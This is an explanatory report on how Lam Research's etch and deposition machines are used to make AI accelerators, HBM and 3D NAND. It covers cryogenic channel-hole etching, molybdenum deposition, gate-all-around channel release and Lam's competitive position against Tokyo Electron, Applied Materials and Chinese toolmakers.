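# Lam Research's etch and deposition tools in the making of AI accelerators and high-bandwidth memory

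## Where do etch and deposition come into making an AI accelerator?

Lam Research, founded in 1980 and based in Fremont, California, makes machines for processing silicon wafers, the thin discs on which chipmakers build integrated circuits. Most of its machines either etch a wafer, removing chosen material, or deposit thin films of new material on it. Making an advanced chip can take hundreds of steps, and chipmakers repeat etch and deposition many times.

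Lam Research's executives say that spending on artificial intelligence drives demand for its machines. Its chief executive, Tim Archer, linked record revenue in the quarter ending in June 2026 to "AI-driven demand" (Lam Research, 2026). Judging that claim requires knowing what an AI accelerator consists of and which parts the machines work on.

### The parts of an accelerator, and who makes them

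An AI accelerator is a processor designed to do the very large numbers of multiplications and additions that neural networks require. The accelerator a data center installs is a package containing several separate pieces of silicon, called dies. One or more processor dies do the arithmetic, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit beside them. Each stack is made of DRAM dies. DRAM is fast working memory that stores each bit as charge in a tiny capacitor. Copper-filled holes through the silicon, called through-silicon vias (TSVs), carry signals up and down the stack.

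The memory sits this close because a processor can calculate only as fast as its data arrive. In many designs, the processor and the memory both sit on a silicon interposer, a slab of silicon with several layers of metal wiring that run sideways between the dies. Silicon Semiconductor's *High memory bandwidth in the spotlight*, an interview with the Lam executive Aaron Fellis, gives the wires' width as less than a micrometer.

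Packages are also getting larger. Chipmakers measure them against the reticle size, the largest area a lithography machine can expose in one shot. On Lam's July 2026 earnings call, Archer predicted AI packages of more than nine times that area, about three times the size of today's mainstream designs, according to Statementdog's transcript, *科林研發 (LRCX) 2026 Q4 法說會逐字稿*.

Flash storage is elsewhere in the data center, in solid-state drives. It is slower than DRAM but keeps its contents without power. The current kind is 3D NAND, which stacks memory cells in hundreds of layers. Archer counts it as AI hardware because models now work with longer inputs and keep more data between sessions, all of which has to be stored.

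Lam sells its etch machines to chipmakers, not normally to data center operators. Lam Research's *Form 10-K* (2025), its annual report to the US securities regulator, lists Samsung Electronics and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) among its most significant customers. TSMC is a foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs. It makes processor dies for accelerator designers such as Nvidia, which has no wafer factories of its own. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make HBM. A packaging plant joins the processor dies and HBM, and the designer then sells the accelerators to server makers and cloud companies.

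Demand for AI therefore reaches Lam indirectly, through several other companies, when a chipmaker decides to add capacity or move to a new manufacturing process. Chipmakers' factories also serve other markets. The market-research firm Gartner (2026) counted more than $200 billion in sales of AI processors and more than $30 billion in sales of HBM in 2025, but HBM was only 23% of the DRAM market. A machine that Lam sells to a DRAM maker may well be used to make memory for laptops and phones.

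### One cycle, from film to finished wire

Chipmakers use both etch and deposition to make the copper wiring on a processor die and on the interposer. They etch trenches in an insulator and deposit copper to fill them, rather than carving wires out of a sheet of metal. The industry calls this sequence damascene.

The cycle starts with a film of insulator. In chemical vapor deposition (CVD), gases flow over the wafer and react at its surface to form a solid film. Heat can drive the reaction, but too much would damage the layers already in place. Many machines therefore use a plasma, a gas in which an electric field has knocked electrons off some of the atoms and molecules. Along with ions and free electrons, a plasma contains neutral fragments called radicals, which react so readily that the film can form at a lower temperature.

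Patterning comes next. The wafer is coated with photoresist, a light-sensitive material, and a lithography scanner projects the image of the wiring onto it. A developer then dissolves the resist where the trenches should go. The remaining resist forms a mask that leaves the insulator exposed in the gaps.

The etch copies that pattern downward. Radicals from a plasma react with the exposed insulator and turn it into gas, which a pump removes. Radicals move in every direction, so on their own they would etch sideways beneath the mask as well as down. Ions make the etching directional. Because they are charged, the electric field just above the wafer accelerates them almost straight down. They strike the trench floor hard and speed up the reaction there, while few hit the walls. This combined use of radicals and ions is called reactive ion etching.

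Two ratios describe how hard a given etch is. Selectivity is how much faster the etch removes the target than the material meant to stay. If it removes the insulator ten times as fast as the mask, a mask 50 nanometers thick will be gone once the trench is 500 nanometers deep. A deeper trench needs a thicker mask, a tougher one or a more selective etch. Aspect ratio is depth divided by width, so a trench 500 nanometers deep and 50 wide has an aspect ratio of 10. As the ratio rises, it becomes harder for fresh reactants to reach the bottom and for waste gas to escape, so etching the far deeper holes in memory chips is a specialty of its own.

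Filling the trench takes several kinds of deposition. Copper atoms drift into insulators and damage them, so a thin barrier has to line the walls first. In a narrow trench, the gas used in CVD can react near the top and close the opening before the bottom has filled. Atomic layer deposition (ALD) avoids this by splitting the reaction into two steps. A first gas sticks to the surface until it has occupied every available site. The machine then flushes out the excess and lets in a second gas, which reacts only with what the first one left. Each round adds at most about one atomic layer, on the floor and the walls alike. ALD is slow because each round adds so little. At a tenth of a nanometer per round, a 5-nanometer film takes 50 rounds.

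A thin conducting "seed" layer of copper goes on top of the barrier, and electroplating adds the rest of the copper. The wafer sits in a bath of dissolved copper and acts as the negative electrode, so copper ions pick up electrons at its surface and become metal. Additives in the bath slow the growth near the top of the trench and speed it up at the bottom, so the trench fills upward without leaving a hollow. A polishing machine then grinds off the excess copper, and the next layer can begin.

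Chipmakers clean the wafer between many of these steps. Liquid chemicals remove residue left by the etch, and a plasma tool strips stray film from the wafer's edge, because even one particle that flakes off and lands on a working circuit can ruin a chip.

### What Lam does not make

Lam could supply the tools for much of that cycle, including the insulator film, etch, plating and cleaning steps. The product list in its annual report covers deposition, etch and clean. It doesn't include lithography scanners, polishing machines, ion implanters (which shoot impurities into silicon to change how it conducts) or sputtering machines, which usually lay the copper seed.

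The most important tool that Lam doesn't make is the scanner. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of scanners that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, according to TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025*, and the most advanced chips depend on them for their finest patterns. Lam's closest product is Aether, a photoresist applied dry instead of as a liquid. Lam Research's *Coming Soon to a Computer Near You* presents it as part of the patterning for 2-nanometer chips, but a wafer coated with Aether still needs another company's scanner. Aether also brings Lam into competition with Japan's Tokyo Electron, which had 91% of the world market in 2025 for coater/developers, the machines that apply and develop resist, according to the research firm Envalith.

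### Lam's position and its rivals

Archer said in July 2026 that Lam has more than 40,000 conductor-etch chambers installed worldwide. Conductor etch shapes silicon and metals, the electrically active materials, while dielectric etch cuts insulators. A chamber is the vessel in which a wafer is exposed to plasma, and one machine usually has several, so the number of machines is much smaller. The figure includes chambers used to make all kinds of chips, and it excludes dielectric etch and deposition.

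Lam's share of yearly world spending on wafer fab equipment (WFE), the machines that process wafers, rose from 9.1% in 2024 to 11.2% in 2025, according to the analyst Castellano's *Applied Materials Faces Market Share Test as Global Chip Equipment Spending Surges* (2026). ASML had 23.0%. The share of Applied Materials, Lam's largest direct rival, fell from 20.0% to 17.9%.

That total includes scanners and other machines that Lam does not sell. Lam calls the part of WFE it has products for its served available market (SAM), and Archer said in July that the SAM was moving toward a target in the high 30s as a percentage of WFE. If the SAM is still below that level, and if Lam and Castellano count WFE in roughly the same way, 11.2% of all WFE is around 30% or more of the spending Lam competes for. This rough estimate combines etch, deposition and cleaning. The trend in Lam's share is clearer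 than its level. Castellano (2026) reports in *Applied Materials Lost Share Across Key Semiconductor Equipment Markets in 2025* that Lam gained share within its served market in 2025, while Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron lost share within theirs.

Morningstar's *Lam Research Corp LRCX* ranks Lam first in etch and a clear second in deposition but gives no percentages. Envalith estimates that Tokyo Electron had 23% of the dry (plasma) etch market in 2025. If Morningstar's ranking holds for that year and that definition of etch, Lam had more than 23%. How much more is uncertain, but several other companies share the rest of the market.

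Lam's annual report names these main competitors:

| Market | Some of Lam's product families | Main rivals Lam names |
|---|---|---|
| Deposition | VECTOR, Striker, ALTUS, SABRE | Applied Materials; also ASM International and Wonik IPS in ALD and plasma-enhanced CVD |
| Etch | Kiyo, Flex, Vantex, Syndion | Applied Materials, Hitachi, Tokyo Electron |
| Wet clean | EOS, Da Vinci, SP Series | Screen, Semes, Tokyo Electron |

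The report names no Chinese company there, though it warns that government support could strengthen domestic toolmakers in China. MarketPublishers' *Global Dry Etching Equipment Competitive Landscape Professional Research Report 2025* already lists two of these toolmakers, Advanced Micro-Fabrication Equipment (AMEC) and NAURA, among the major makers of dry-etch machines. In deposition, 24/7 Wall St.'s *China’s Semiconductor Equipment Companies Gain Share Despite U.S. Sanctions* (2026) highlights Piotech, which sells plasma-enhanced CVD and ALD systems.

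*Inside Beijing’s Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On* (Dohmen and Feldgoise, 2026) found that Chinese firms held 10.2% of the world market for etch and clean tools in 2025 and 9.8% for deposition tools, compared with 0.2% for lithography. Their deposition share had grown by 2.4 percentage points in a year. Lam probably faces most of this competition inside China, where domestic machines made up about 35% of the tools installed in chip factories in 2025, up from about 25% the year before (Wang, 2026, *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs*). US export controls have helped Chinese toolmakers by keeping American suppliers from selling to some Chinese customers.

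None of these numbers shows that a Chinese machine can do the hardest steps in making an AI accelerator, because a share of sales combines easy steps with difficult ones. Nine of ten listed Chinese toolmakers increased their revenue in the first half of 2026, but their gross margins mostly did not rise, according to *China's chip-tool makers are winning share and paying for it in margins* (Hsiao, 2026). An official of the Chinese equipment makers' association told Yicai Global that dozens of firms now cover every process, with no major differences between their products (*China’s Chipmaking Equipment Industry Faces Shake-Out After Players Multiply, Insiders Say*).

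### How a machine becomes tool of record

A chipmaker chooses its etch machines while developing a new manufacturing process. It compares candidate machines for each step on their results on the wafer, defects, output per hour, reliability and total running cost. Engineers adjust the gases, pressure, power and timing until the step works with the steps before and after it. The chosen machine becomes the tool of record, which means the chipmaker has qualified it for that step in volume production. As output grows, the chipmaker generally buys more of the same machine.

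Switching to a rival's machine later is slow, even when its specifications look just as good. A slightly different trench wall alters how the barrier coats it, which alters how the copper fills it. Electrical tests may not reveal the fault until weeks or months later, after many more steps. So the chipmaker has to run trial wafers through the rest of the line, check the yield (the proportion of working chips) and often readjust neighboring steps, all on equipment that could have been making chips for sale. According to Lam's annual report, a manufacturer generally keeps its selection for that application and technology node, or generation of process, as long as the machines perform to specification.

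The protection covers only one step at one customer for one generation. Competitors get another chance with the next generation, so a company has to keep winning these positions to hold its share. The protection also works against Lam wherever a customer chose a rival's tool first, as Lam acknowledges in its annual report. On Archer's call, Lam reported several new tool-of-record positions for Akara, its latest conductor-etch machine, including some for the most demanding gate etches, which help form a transistor's switch.

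### Indispensable steps and irreplaceable suppliers

Lam Research also writes in its results release that nearly every advanced chip involves its technology. That may well be true, but it would be true even if Lam's machines did only one step out of hundreds, and Applied Materials could plausibly make the same claim.

A step can be indispensable, meaning nobody can make the chip without it, even if the company that supplies the machines for it is replaceable. A supplier is irreplaceable if no other company could make machines that do the step well enough and deliver the number needed in time. ASML's EUV scanners come close to being both indispensable and irreplaceable. Depositing an insulating film is indispensable, but Applied Materials, ASM International and others also sell machines that do it.

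How easily a chipmaker could replace Lam depends on how long it can wait. If Lam's machines stopped arriving next month, a factory that had qualified them would have no quick substitute. Over a process generation, the chipmaker could qualify another supplier if that supplier had the capacity. It might not at present, since Archer describes supply shortages across the industry.

Competition may be changing in the channel-hole etch for 3D NAND, which drills through the whole stack of memory layers. Current 3D NAND requires this step, and it is one of the jobs Lam sells its Vantex machines for. Tokyo Electron is strong in etch generally but previously had 0% of this step, according to Envalith's *Tokyo Electron Interview Report*. From 2026 it is introducing a cryogenic machine, which etches at very low temperature and at a stated 2.5 times the speed of conventional systems. Lam also has cryogenic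 etching, so the comparison with conventional systems doesn't show which company's machine is better. Chipmakers will decide that when they choose the tool of record for their next generations of flash.

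## How are the deep, narrow holes in 3D NAND and DRAM cut and filled?

A channel hole in 3D NAND runs down through the stack of layers, and memory cells form around its wall, one at each level. Etching billions of these holes at once lets a chipmaker add storage by adding layers, without printing finer patterns. According to Statementdog, Lam's finance chief, Doug Bettinger, said in July 2026 that chipmakers were moving to 256 layers and beyond mainly for servers' solid-state drives. These drives hold training data, saved copies of models, and the data that models keep between sessions.

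### From a stack of films to a string of cells

The chipmaker first deposits alternating films of silicon oxide and silicon nitride, and each pair will become one level of memory cells. Semiconductor Engineering's *Cryogenic Etch* puts the spacing between levels at about 40 nanometers, so a hole 10 micrometers deep passes through roughly 250 of them. To add more levels, chipmakers build a second stack, or tier, on top of the first. Shorter tiers are easier to etch, but each extra tier adds steps, and its holes have to line up with the ones below.

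Photoresist would wear away long before the etch reached the bottom of the hole. The chipmaker therefore deposits a hard mask, a thick carbon film that survives much longer, and adds a glass layer and photoresist on top. Shallow etches copy the pattern from the resist into the glass and then the carbon. The main etch then cuts through every oxide and nitride film.

Ions damage the oxide they strike, so a wet etch cleans the walls. Deposition machines then line the hole with oxide, nitride, oxide and polysilicon (silicon made of many small crystals), in that order, and fill the core with more oxide. The nitride in this lining stores data by trapping electrons. The polysilicon carries current along the hole, and the trapped electrons change how easily the current flows.

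The nitride films in the original stack were placeholders for the gates that control the cells. To replace them, the chipmaker etches long slits through the stack. Hot phosphoric acid enters through the slits and dissolves the nitride, leaving the oxide layers with gaps between them. Metal then fills the gaps, and each sheet of metal becomes a word line, which controls the cells on its level. The acid step doesn't always give repeatable results, and chipmakers are considering vapor etches to replace it, according to *Low-temperature etching of silicon oxide and silicon nitride with hydrogen fluoride* (Lill, Wang and colleagues, 2024).

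### Why molybdenum is displacing tungsten

The metal has to travel down a slit and then sideways into hundreds of narrow gaps, so chipmakers deposit it by ALD. They have usually used tungsten. The common tungsten source gas contains fluorine, which can attack the surrounding oxide, and Lam Research (2016) introduced a low-fluorine tungsten process for 3D NAND and DRAM. Conventional tungsten wiring also needs a barrier layer, which conducts poorly and takes up space. In a gap 20 nanometers high, a 3-nanometer barrier on both the floor and the ceiling would leave only 14 nanometers for tungsten.

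Molybdenum needs no barrier. It also conducts better than tungsten in very thin films, although the two are about equal in bulk. When a wire is thinner than the average distance an electron travels between collisions, electrons also scatter off its surfaces, which raises its resistance. Ashtiani (2026), in *Scaling 3D chips with molybdenum-based metallisation*, explains that a metal's suitability for such wires depends on both this distance and its bulk resistivity. The distance is shorter in molybdenum than in tungsten, so molybdenum's resistance rises less as the wire gets thinner.

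Lam launched ALTUS Halo, its ALD machine for molybdenum, in February 2025. The molybdenum source is a solid, so the machine has to vaporize it and carry it evenly to the wafer while carefully controlling the temperature. Lam claims resistance is more than 50% better than with conventional tungsten in most cases, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *Lam Research ushers in new era of semiconductor metallisation*. The gain will depend on how thin the wire is and how much room the tungsten's barrier layer took up.

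Micron's head of NAND development said the machine had let the company bring molybdenum into mass production, which is better evidence that it works in a factory. When the machine launched, flash makers with factories in Korea and Singapore had begun to adopt it, as had some advanced logic factories, while DRAM makers were still developing their processes. Ashtiani, who runs Lam's metal-deposition business, expects molybdenum to replace tungsten only in the layers where thin-film resistance is a problem.

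### How little reaches the bottom

A hole 100 nanometers wide and 10 micrometers deep has an aspect ratio of 100. The gas in an etch chamber is so thin that an argon atom typically travels about 5 millimeters before it hits another atom, so particles inside the hole collide with the walls and hardly ever with each other. A slow neutral particle leaves the wall in a random direction, as likely up as down, and most go back out of the top.

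Lill, Berry and colleagues (2023), in *Dry etching in the presence of physisorption of neutrals at lower temperatures*, give a standard formula for gas flow through a long tube of diameter *d* and length *L*. For particles with average speed *v*, the flow is proportional to π*vd*³/12*L*, while the number entering the top is proportional to π*vd*²/16. Dividing the first by the second gives the fraction that gets through:

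4*d*/3*L* = (4 × 100) / (3 × 10,000) ≈ 0.013, or 1.3%.

This is an upper limit on the supply of fresh reactant. Particles that reach the bottom without reacting can bounce and strike it again, but at most 1.3% of those that enter the hole can react there.

Karahashi, Ito and Hamaguchi (2026), in *Beam experiments for reactive ion etching of silicon (Si)-based materials*, put the figure for radicals at about 1%. The small difference is probably due to rounding. They give the figure as background and didn't measure it, so it is not an independent check on the formula. They argue that ions have to do most of the etching in such a hole.

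They fired one kind of ion at a time at silicon, oxide and nitride, with energies of 300 to 1,000 electronvolts. At 1,000 electronvolts, ions made of one silicon atom and three halogen atoms removed more material than single halogen ions did. At low energies, ions that combined silicon with only one halogen atom deposited silicon on the surface. Etching produces silicon-halogen fragments like these as waste. Some return to the surface as ions, and those with low energy and only one halogen atom can partly refill the hole. Production etches of this kind use higher energies, about 5,000 to 6,000 electronvolts in Lill and colleagues' 2024 experiments.

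Ions must also travel almost straight down to reach the floor of the hole without hitting the wall. In a hole 100 times as deep as it is wide, an ion that enters at one edge and heads toward the opposite side can be at most 0.57 degrees off vertical, the angle whose tangent is 1/100. An ion that enters at the center can be off by only half as much. Ions at larger angles hit the wall and lose their charge, but many glance off as fast neutral atoms with enough energy to etch farther down.

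### Slowing, bowing, twisting and mask wear

As the hole deepens, fewer neutrals and ions reach the bottom and the etch slows. According to Lill and colleagues, slow neutrals contribute almost nothing in a conventional process once the aspect ratio reaches about 10.

A slow etch also gives stray ions more time to hit the walls, which can make the hole bulge, usually near the top. Engineers call this bowing. Conventional etches protect the walls with a carbon-rich film from fluorocarbon gases, but too much film narrows the opening and blocks the supply of etchant. The film also builds up unevenly on the oxide and nitride layers. *Etching-to-deposition transition in SiO2/Si3N4 using CHxFy ion-based plasma etching* (An, Oh and colleagues, 2025) reports atomic simulations in which oxygen from the oxide carried carbon away as gas, while nitrogen from the nitride removed less carbon this way and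 a carbon film collected there.

A hole twists when it drifts sideways or loses its round shape. Uneven film growth can cause twisting, and so can electric charge on the insulating walls, which deflects later ions. A hole that twists far enough may not line up with the matching hole in the next tier.

The mask wears away too. At a selectivity of five, etching a 10-micrometer hole uses up 2 micrometers of the carbon mask, and a thicker mask deepens the opening that particles have to pass through. In *Reaction mechanism for HF based cryogenic plasma etching of SiO2*, Yook, Lee and colleagues (2026) simulated a hole with an aspect ratio of 54 in the oxide alone and 64 with the mask included.

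An engineer can adjust more than 30 settings to balance these problems, including gas flow, temperature, power and time. Lam also pulses the plasma to switch between etching and protecting the walls. Engineers at the memory maker Macronix used a machine-learning model with data from 25 wafers to adjust 33 settings. Semiconductor Engineering reports that the new recipe reduced distortion and made the cells' behavior more predictable.

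### What the cold changes

Cryogenic etching cools the wafer, typically to between just below 0 °C and about −70 °C. The name is imprecise, since these temperatures are far above that of liquid nitrogen.

Conventional etching relies on radicals that form chemical bonds with the surface. On a cold surface, whole gas molecules also stick through weak electrical attraction, a process called physisorption. They stay there until an ion strikes and supplies the energy for them to react. A typical plasma contains 10 to 100 times as many whole molecules as radicals, so cooling the surface makes much more reactant available.

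The rate at which molecules leave the surface rises steeply with temperature. Lill and colleagues give it as proportional to e^(−*E*/*kT*), where *E* is the binding energy, *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. With a binding energy of 0.5 electronvolts, near the upper end for physisorption, cooling the surface from 30 °C to −70 °C makes a molecule stay about 12,000 times as long.

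Newer processes combine the cold with hydrogen fluoride (HF), which reacts with oxide as follows:

SiO₂ + 4HF → SiF₄ + 2H₂O.

The silicon leaves as a gas. Some of the water stays on the cold surface in a layer a few nanometers thick, where HF dissolves and becomes an acid that attacks the oxide faster. The reaction makes this water at the bottom of the hole, where it has trouble escaping, so the etch depends less on what arrives from above. HF also replaces much of the fluorocarbon gas that clogs the opening, and its molecules are lighter and move faster. In *State-of-the-art plasma etch process and technologies for high aspect ratio pattern*, Tomura, Honda and Kihara (2023) describe a cryogenic chemistry with light molecules that they developed at Tokyo Electron.

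Too much cooling slows the etch, because below a certain temperature the water layer thickens and shields the oxide from ions. In Yook and colleagues' simulation, the etch was fastest with the wafer holder at −70 °C and slowed sharply below that. Nitride can also slow the etch, because HF turns it into a salt that can coat the surface. When Lill and colleagues cooled wafers from 28 °C to −15.5 °C, oxide etched 36% faster but nitride 15% slower. A recipe has to suit both materials, since the hole passes through hundreds of films of each.

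Researchers disagree about why cold etching slows less with depth. Lill and colleagues proposed in a 2023 review that physisorbed molecules creep down the walls, adding to the supply. Yook and colleagues included this movement in their model but found it made little difference. They caution that the model may have hidden the effect by leaving out molecules that detach from the surface on their own.

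### The published etch rates

In a 2024 paper, Lill and colleagues at Lam, the University of Colorado and the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory etched test stacks of oxide and nitride for five minutes in a commercial etch machine. One recipe made HF inside the plasma from separate fluorine and hydrogen gases, and the other fed in HF directly, with about 5% phosphorus trifluoride and small amounts of other gases. The wafer holder was at −20 °C, but ions heated the wafer's surface to about 10 °C. Feeding in HF directly roughly doubled the etch rate.

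The team also tried short bursts of water plasma between HF steps, which made the holes 1.5 times as deep for the same HF time. They did this in a different chamber, one that manufacturers don't use for this kind of deep etching, so the gain may not carry over to production.

Yook and colleagues, at the University of Michigan and Samsung, simulated etching a 100-nanometer hole in pure oxide. They had adjusted the model to fit Tokyo Electron's measurements, so its agreement with those measurements doesn't independently confirm it. The model is more useful for showing how etching slows as the hole deepens. In the simulation, the etch rate fell to half its starting value at an aspect ratio of about 11 at 30 °C and about 31 at −70 °C.

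| Work | Material | Holder temperature | Depth reached | Average rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lill and colleagues, separate gases | Oxide and nitride | −20 °C | 1.5 µm | 310 nm/min |
| Lill and colleagues, HF | Oxide and nitride | −20 °C | 3.2 µm | 640 nm/min |
| Tokyo Electron, HF | Oxide and nitride | −60 °C | 10 µm | 350 nm/min |
| Yook and colleagues, simulation | Oxide | −70 °C | about 3 µm | 295 nm/min |
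| Yook and colleagues, simulation | Oxide | 30 °C | about 0.8 µm | 83 nm/min |

Lam's rate of 640 nanometers a minute doesn't show that its process is faster than Tokyo Electron's, at 350, because Tokyo Electron's hole was three times as deep and the last few micrometers are the slowest to etch. TechPowerUp's *Tokyo Electron Develops Memory Channel Hole Etching for 400+ Layer 3D NAND* reports that Tokyo Electron's process took 33 minutes to etch 10 micrometers, or about 300 nanometers a minute. A fair comparison would need the same stack, mask, hole width and final depth, and the same limits on bowing and twisting.

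### Lam Cryo 3.0 and the challenge from Tokyo Electron

Lam introduced Cryo 3.0, its third generation of cryogenic etching, in July 2024. Lam claims the process reaches depths of 10 micrometers and etches 2.5 times as fast as conventional processes, the same multiple that Tokyo Electron claims for its new machine. Lam has not disclosed which gases Cryo 3.0 uses, so the 2024 experiments support the general approach but don't test it directly.

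Lam also claims that the width of the hole deviates by less than 0.1% from top to bottom, but this is a percentage of the hole's depth. Tae Won Kim, who heads Lam's dielectric-etch business, told Semiconductor Engineering that the allowed deviation is 10 nanometers, which Lam divides by the depth of 10 micrometers. In a hole 100 nanometers wide, that deviation is 10% of the width, which is still hard to achieve across billions of holes. A deviation of 0.1% of the width would be 0.1 nanometers, less than the width of an atom.

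Lam also claims that the technology uses 40% less energy per wafer and lowers emissions by up to 90%. The industry association SEMI (2025) gave Lam an award for the technology but noted that nobody had independently verified the emissions estimate. Praise from the consultancy Counterpoint Research deserves somewhat less weight because Lam sponsored its white paper on the subject (Lam Research, 2024).

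Lam's installed machines are stronger evidence of its position. In July 2024 it reported that more than 7,500 of its chambers were doing deep dielectric etching in NAND production, and that nearly 1,000 of them were cryogenic. Chipmakers had processed five million wafers with its cryogenic etch, in volume production since 2019. About seven in eight of the chambers were not yet cryogenic, so Lam had many existing customers to convert. Cryo 3.0 works with both the newer Vantex machines and the Flex machines that all the major memory makers use for 3D NAND.

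Tokyo Electron introduced its first cryogenic etcher in 2023, and Semiconductor Engineering now names it and Lam as the dominant suppliers of cryogenic etching for volume production. Envalith's figure of 0% for the channel-hole step can still be right, because flash also needs deep etches for slits and contacts. Tokyo Electron's best chance to sell its 2026 channel-hole machine is probably the move to flash with more than 400 layers, when chipmakers will choose their machines again. The company's engineers estimate that such chips will need holes at least 8 micrometers deep in each tier if chipmakers keep using two tiers.

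### Capacitor holes in DRAM

AI systems use DRAM in HBM, which holds a model's parameters and intermediate results, and in ordinary server memory (DDR5 and LPDDR5), which serves the central processors that prepare data and manage the work. Both need the same tiny capacitors, but HBM also needs TSVs, which require a different deep etch.

A capacitor must store enough charge for the chip to read reliably. The amount it stores depends largely on the area of its plates, so chipmakers build it upright. They deposit a thick oxide with thin nitride layers for support, add a hard mask and etch a hole for each capacitor. They then deposit a metal electrode that lines the hole. A wet etch removes the surrounding oxide, leaving a tall metal cylinder or pillar held up by the nitride. ALD coats the exposed metal with a very thin insulator and then the second electrode.

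The holes quickly get harder to make as cells shrink. The side area of a cylinder is π times its diameter times its height, so halving the diameter means doubling the height to keep the same area, which quadruples the aspect ratio. For example, a hole 30 nanometers wide and 1.5 micrometers deep has an aspect ratio of 50, and by the long-tube formula about 2.7% of neutrals would reach the bottom. This hole is much shallower than a NAND hole, but 5-nanometer errors on both sides would add up to a third of its width.

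Cold etching might help here too. If molecules move down the walls, that movement should matter more in narrower holes, because in Lill and colleagues' formula the flow through the gas shrinks with the cube of the diameter, while the flow along the walls shrinks only in proportion to the diameter.

Lam is also selling more deposition tools for the wiring in DRAM. Archer said on the July 2026 call that customers were adopting its VECTOR machines for hard masks used to pattern low-k films, insulators that reduce electrical interference between wires. Lam designs the mask film and the etch together and claims that this saves customers more than 20% compared with traditional approaches. Other VECTOR machines deposit diffusion barriers, which keep metal from drifting. Lam says its barriers lower capacitance by about 5% compared with competing technologies, which would let signals travel slightly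 faster.

### What 4F-squared and 3D DRAM would demand

A cell in today's DRAM usually takes up an area of 6*F*², where *F* is roughly half the spacing between the chip's finest repeated lines. The planned 4*F*² design would stand the transistor upright, with the capacitor above it and a signal wire below. Each cell would take up a third less area, so 50% more cells would fit in the same space.

Chipmakers would have to etch dense rows of thin silicon pillars without letting them lean, then wrap a gate around each one. Conductor etchers such as Lam's Akara would etch the pillars, and the gates would need ALD to coat the vertical surfaces. The buried wires would be long and very thin, which is why Lam lists 4F-squared DRAM among the intended uses of ALTUS Halo. The design would still need tall capacitors, so chipmakers would still have to etch deep holes.

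3D DRAM would stack cells in layers, as 3D NAND does. Yook and colleagues expect its aspect ratios to exceed 100. Many proposed designs lay the capacitor on its side. Chipmakers would etch down through the stack, then sideways into each layer, and deposit the electrodes and insulator in those cavities. Lam and Tokyo Electron could both use some, but not all, of what they have learned from 3D NAND. One widely studied version starts with alternating films of silicon and silicon-germanium, and the HF chemistry that works so well on oxide and nitride would not be enough to etch those films.

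## What do these tools do for gate-all-around transistors, HBM stacks and packages?

A transistor on a processor die is a switch in which the voltage on a gate controls whether current flows through a silicon channel between two terminals, the source and the drain. The shorter the channel, the harder it is for the gate to shut off the current completely. For more than a decade, the most advanced chips have used the FinFET, in which the channel is an upright fin and the gate covers three of its sides. A gate-all-around transistor replaces the fin with a stack of thin horizontal silicon sheets, and the gate wraps around every side of each sheet.

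Most of the etching for a FinFET goes straight down. A gate-all-around transistor also needs sideways etches that remove material from between its sheets without damaging them.

### Carving sheets out of a layered block

The chipmaker first grows alternating layers of silicon and silicon-germanium by epitaxy, a form of CVD in which each new layer continues the crystal underneath. The silicon-germanium is removed later. *New structure transistors for advanced technology node CMOS ICs*, a 2024 review, gives a growth temperature below 650 °C.

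A plasma etch then cuts the block into fins. Semiconductor Engineering's *What's Different About Next-Gen Transistors* explains that the walls must be vertical because each sheet works as a separate transistor, and a sloping wall would make some sheets wider than others. The two materials also etch differently, so the recipe has to balance cutting with protecting the walls.

Lam sells Akara and the older Kiyo for conductor etches like this one. Lam claims Akara's plasma source responds 100 times as fast as earlier sources, which should help a recipe that changes conditions within milliseconds. When Lam launched Akara, it said chipmakers had already chosen the tool for several gate-all-around steps and placed repeat orders, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *Lam Research unveils 'most advanced' Conductor Etch Technology*. Those orders are stronger evidence for Akara than the TSMC executive's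 endorsement in the same announcement, which praised plasma etching in general without mentioning Akara.

Next the chipmaker builds a temporary "dummy" gate across the fin and cuts away the fin on either side of the gate, exposing the ends of the layers. A sideways etch removes a few nanometers of silicon-germanium from each end, and deposition fills the notches with insulator. These inner spacers separate the gate from the source and drain, and the depth of the notches sets the length of the gate. Liquid etchants tend to leave a curved notch, and a later etch can then break through the spacer and let the gate metal touch the source or drain.

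Researchers at Hitachi found a rounded notch even with a dry etch. They traced it to a germanium-rich layer that the earlier fin etch had apparently left on the walls, and fixed it by adjusting that etch. Interactions like this between steps are one reason chipmakers are slow to replace a tool of record.

The chipmaker then grows the source and drain by epitaxy, removes the dummy gate and etches away the remaining silicon-germanium, leaving the silicon sheets suspended between source and drain. This last etch is called the channel release.

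### How selective the release etch must be

The release etch works inward from both edges of the sheet. If a sheet is 80 nanometers wide, the etch has to travel 40 nanometers from each side. At a selectivity of 87, silicon that is exposed the whole time loses

40 / 87 ≈ 0.46 nanometers

from each exposed face. Nicolas Loubet of IBM told Semiconductor Engineering that a process should typically lose 0.5 nanometers of silicon or less, so there is almost no margin. Narrow sheets on the same wafer come free sooner and then sit in the etchant until the wide ones are finished.

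A team at Fudan University measured the effect in *Influence of Device Structure and Manufacturing Thermal Budget on Channel Release Module* (2026). They etched sheets 10 nanometers thick and 25 to 80 nanometers wide with chlorine trifluoride gas, at room temperature and without plasma. The narrowest sheets were free after 50 seconds, and all of them after 100. The selectivity was 87, compared with published figures of 49 for a remote-plasma etch and 1.3 for one with strong ion bombardment. At a selectivity of 1.3, the etch would consume the sheets long before it freed them.

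Even so, the center of the narrowest sheet lost 0.97 nanometers from each face, or almost a fifth of its thickness, while the widest lost 0.48 nanometers. The 2024 review calls for a selectivity above 100, which the gas etch did not reach. The team used simplified test structures and did not measure working transistors.

Earlier steps can make the release harder. When the Fudan researchers heated samples to 700 °C for half an hour, germanium spread into the silicon, and the later etch ran slower and removed 0.4 nanometers more silicon per face. The source and drain also squeeze the sheets, which can bend as the etch removes the material between them. *A Novel Si Nanosheet Channel Release Process* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2023) proposes splitting the etch into several stages to release the stress gradually.

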